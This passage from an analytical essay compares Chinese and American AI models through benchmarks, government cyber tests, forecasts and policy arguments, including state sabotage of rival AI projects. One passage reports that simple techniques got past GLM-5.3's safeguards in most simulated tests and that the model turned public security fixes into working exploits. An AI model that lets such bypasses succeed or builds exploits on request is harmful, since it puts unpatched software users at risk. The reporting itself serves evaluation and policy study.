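Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 this made little difference, because Chinese labs built the best open-weight models. But the estimates leave out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and most of ByteDance's models. If one of those is better than K3.1 Pro, the gap between the countries is smaller than estimated.

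The measured gap between V4-Pro and US models depends heavily on the tests used. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published scores put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest. CAISI's tests showed a much larger gap, most of which came from three tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Test | Subject | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
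|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private questions | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench, unpublished | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 71 |

One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the tests. They can train on questions like those in a public benchmark, and the answers may also end up in the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. But secrecy cannot explain all of the difference in V4-Pro's results, because CAISI built its hacking test from challenges on a university's training platform,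 and V4-Pro did no better on it than on the unpublished tests. The mathematics contest is too easy to separate the two models. V4-Pro is probably both better prepared for well-known tests and weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks.

CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, so it has an interest in finding a large gap, which makes the controls look effective. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported in DeepSeek's favour that V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, after finding earlier DeepSeek models behind on cost.

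Kimi K3's results in July 2026 were even more mixed. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A week later, in British and American government tests of its hacking ability, K3 scored 32.2 per cent at developing attacks on software flaws, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers ran only a few of their usual tests, so the size of this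 gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be due to chance.

The lag is similar in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap AISI measured in hacking was somewhat longer for tasks with many steps.

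### Forecasts made after a strong release

After K3's release, some analysts also gave very low estimates of the gap. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested three to five months. Raschka later calculated a gap of 95 days for K3, which supports Lambert's estimate.

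Extending a trend is even riskier than judging from one release. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* showed that a line through the results on one index reached a gap of zero on 3 December 2026, while 18 benchmarks gave a steady gap of just under five months. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Mozilla's figures could be misread in the same way. The length of tasks models can finish was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few new American releases could change both rates.

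The best Chinese models are probably three to five months behind the best public American models on general tests, and six to eight months behind at hacking and on difficult, unfamiliar work.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons leave out models that labs have trained but not released. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in February and releases it in June, and a Chinese lab releases its equal in September. The public record shows a gap of three months, but the American lab had its model seven months before the Chinese release. The Chinese lab may also have finished its model before releasing it, so the real gap could be anything up to seven months.

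American labs probably hold models back for longer than Chinese labs do. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, whereas Chinese labs have usually released their best models to everyone. Unreleased models matter most for the labs' own research, since a lab can use them to help build its next model.

### When a few months would matter

In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to everyone. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the Z.ai model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI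 found something similar in October. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The delay between the two models helped only those who had found the vulnerabilities, fixed them and updated their software by September.

A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI greatly sped up AI research. Suppose a Chinese lab is four months behind an American one. If both advance at the same pace, it will still be four months behind a year later. Now suppose that AI triples the American lab's pace for that year, and the Chinese lab cannot copy anything. The American lab makes 36 months of progress at the old pace while the Chinese lab makes 12, so the gap grows to 4 + 36 − 12 = 28 months.

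This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table changes one or two of them at a time.

| What happens during the year | Gap at the end, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Both labs keep the old pace | 4 |
| The American lab's pace rises by half; the Chinese lab's stays the same | 10 |
| The Chinese lab's pace triples too, but four months later | 12 |
| The American lab's pace triples; copying doubles the Chinese lab's | 16 |
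| The American lab's pace triples; the Chinese lab's stays the same | 28 |

The 12-month case may be the most realistic of those in which AI triples the leader's pace. If research speeds up once a lab's models are good enough, the Chinese lab should get the same boost four months later, when its models reach that level. It would still match each American model after four months, but in that time the American lab would make as much progress as it used to make in a year.

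At three times the old pace, a lab that was 28 months behind would take a little over nine months to reach the level the leader had been at, though the leader would have advanced further by then.

It is also uncertain whether AI could triple a lab's pace. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an AI that proposes ten times as many experiments does not supply the chips to run them. A shortage of chips would limit the American lab's speed-up, but it would hurt a Chinese lab with far fewer chips even more, because that lab might be unable to test most of its ideas even if its AI researchers were equally good.

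Forecasters disagree widely about when any of this might happen. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's members gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

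If the AI Futures Project is right, the year in the example could begin in 2027, and a Chinese lab would have little time to close the gap before then. On Erdil's median estimate, the labs have another 14 years to copy one another, and China has as long to improve its chips. Money could then matter more than the present gap. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability. Labs that earn more from AI can invest more in it, and those with closed models may be able to train them directly on customer feedback.

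### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 essay on US policy, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States leaves the controls as they are or loosens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by putting AI to use faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

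The case for the longer lead starts with chips. Anthropic argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and that its models then help build their successors. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By this reasoning, Chinese labs have stayed close mainly through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so blocking all three would let the gap grow.

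Distillation alone would not account for such a lead. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected a gap of up to nine months if they lost access to it. The rest would have to come from chips and AI speeding up American research. The US rule on rented chips, in effect since November 2026, does part of what Anthropic wanted. This makes Anthropic's prediction easier to check, because the gap should widen during 2027 if the company is right and officials enforce the rule.

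Anthropic wants the US to lead for political reasons as well as commercial ones. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people for surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI could do much of that work instead. It also notes that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American networks. It argues, too, that labs in a close race will spend less time on safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, according to the essay.

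In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's essay. He noted that the company's chief executive had predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but the essay said 2028. Even if it arrives on time, Ding expects armies and companies to take many years to use it well. Electricity took decades to change how armed forces worked, and then mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

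Ding's argument about slow adoption is persuasive for factories and armies, which have to retrain people and replace equipment. It is much less persuasive for hacking, where an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, or for AI research, where labs can use their own models before anyone else. The complaint about moving deadlines is also weaker since May, as the AI Futures Project and some other forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier. But if transformative AI takes a decade or more, Ding is right that the controls look worse, because China would have time to build its own chip industry in response.

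Both sides are more confident about safety than their evidence justifies. A long lead would let American labs slow down to test a model without being overtaken, but they would not have to do so in Anthropic's first scenario, and they would still be racing one another. Ding cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams in a race choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. When the teams know only their own ability, extra competitors increase the danger if skill matters little, but can reduce it if skill matters a lot. Ding adds that stricter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate on safety, including on chips that would help inspectors verify an agreement.

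Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, which would weaken Chinese competitors, protect Claude from distillation and promote American AI abroad. Its argument could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to look for support from people who do not sell AI models. Ding thinks such people are becoming harder to find, partly because Anthropic has hired so many experts on AI policy.

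### A second group of labs

Some people welcome close competition from China because they fear a monopoly more. If one company or government had AI that nobody else could match for two years, it could charge what it liked, choose who could use the AI and perhaps gain a lasting military advantage. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares open AI models to the open community that stopped one company from controlling access to the web. Mozilla makes open-source software and would like AI to develop the same way.

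American customers can already choose among several American labs, so they may not need Chinese ones to protect them from a commercial monopoly. But Washington can give orders to all of those labs, as Anthropic's customers abroad discovered when they lost Fable 5 in June 2026. Unlike Google, Moonshot is outside Washington's direct control. It is also a strong alternative, since its K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On that index, some of the American lead was Anthropic's and not shared by OpenAI.

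One obvious objection is that Beijing can give Moonshot orders too. Having two groups of labs would limit the US government's power but increase the Chinese government's. Those who care most about preventing a monopoly can reply that each government would at least face an opponent whose AI it could not switch off. That may be enough for a customer in Brazil, but people in China, including dissidents in Xinjiang, would gain no protection from their own government.

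Open weights spread power more widely, but they also give criminals dangerous abilities, and the US and Chinese governments would have to act together to prevent that. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, so Ball has as clear an interest in the question as Krikorian does.

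The smaller the gap, the better a second group can prevent a monopoly. A four-month-old model is good enough for most customers, so K3.1 Pro limits what American companies can charge. If American research sped up as in the example, the best Chinese model might be as outdated as a two-year-old one is today. Chinese labs would still offer cheap AI for ordinary work, but they could not stop an American lab from using far better AI for hacking, weapons or research.

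### Countries outside the contest

The bank JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Most of the world's people live in neither country, and competition between American and Chinese labs offers them at best a choice of supplier. A government in Southeast Asia that adapts Qwen and runs it on Nvidia chips depends on Alibaba for the next model and on Washington for the next chips. Having two suppliers doesn't help it, because each provides something different and neither can replace the other.

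Some smaller countries have built their own models. A public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla, and South Korea funded SK Telecom's model. A single training run may be affordable, since renting the chips for a model like V4-Pro might cost about $12 million. Keeping up is much more expensive, because a national lab would also need to pay for experiments, staff and a new model every few months. A country willing to be a year or two behind could still have a model that nobody can withdraw, for uses such as schools, courts and tax offices.

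A few other countries supply chip technology that both powers need. Anthropic's essay credits the American lead in chips partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. ASML's lithography machines and South Korean memory give the Dutch and South Korean governments more influence over frontier training than a national language model would. However, US export rules cover many of these companies' products, and these countries depend on the United States for defence. They have mostly used their influence to support American policy, so they have not become an independent third force.

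American and Chinese AI are also less separate than talk of a race suggests. Ding cites Perplexity, an American search company that lets subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship trained out. Smaller countries can mix American and Chinese technology in the same way, which gives them some say over how they use AI but almost none over what the frontier labs build next.

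### Sabotage as a veto

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country could block a rival's AI project without matching it. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival could steal its plans, corrupt its training runs, or attack its data centres or their power supply. Because each side knows this, neither should expect to win by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the great powers are already in this position.

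If they are right, Anthropic's first scenario may be unstable, because a two-year American lead that was still growing would give Beijing a reason to attack before the lead became permanent. A gap of a few months might be safer for both sides, since the country behind could hope to catch up. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to bargain.

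Sabotage would work only if the attacker noticed the danger in time. Satellites can show a country a rival's huge data centre, but not whether the models inside have begun to speed up research. If research were moving at three times its old pace, the leader would make three months of progress for each month the attacker remained unsure. The attacker would also have to do lasting damage. A cyberattack might delay one training run by a few weeks, while bombing data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers. Each side would have to decide whether stopping the other's AI was worth that risk, and might not believe the other's threats.

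Governments could also mistake a strong commercial model for a bid for domination, because no test clearly separates the two. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, depends on an event that everyone would recognise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres away from cities. Schmidt used to run Google. When the paper came out, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to American labs, and he now leads AI at Meta. Their theory implies that governments may have to stop the most ambitious projects, so it doesn't simply serve those companies.

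The veto would also be limited to very few countries. The United States and China could probably disrupt each other's largest projects, and Russia might be able to disrupt them too. Brazil or Malaysia could hardly threaten to do so, although their people could lose the AI services they use if American or Chinese data centres were attacked.
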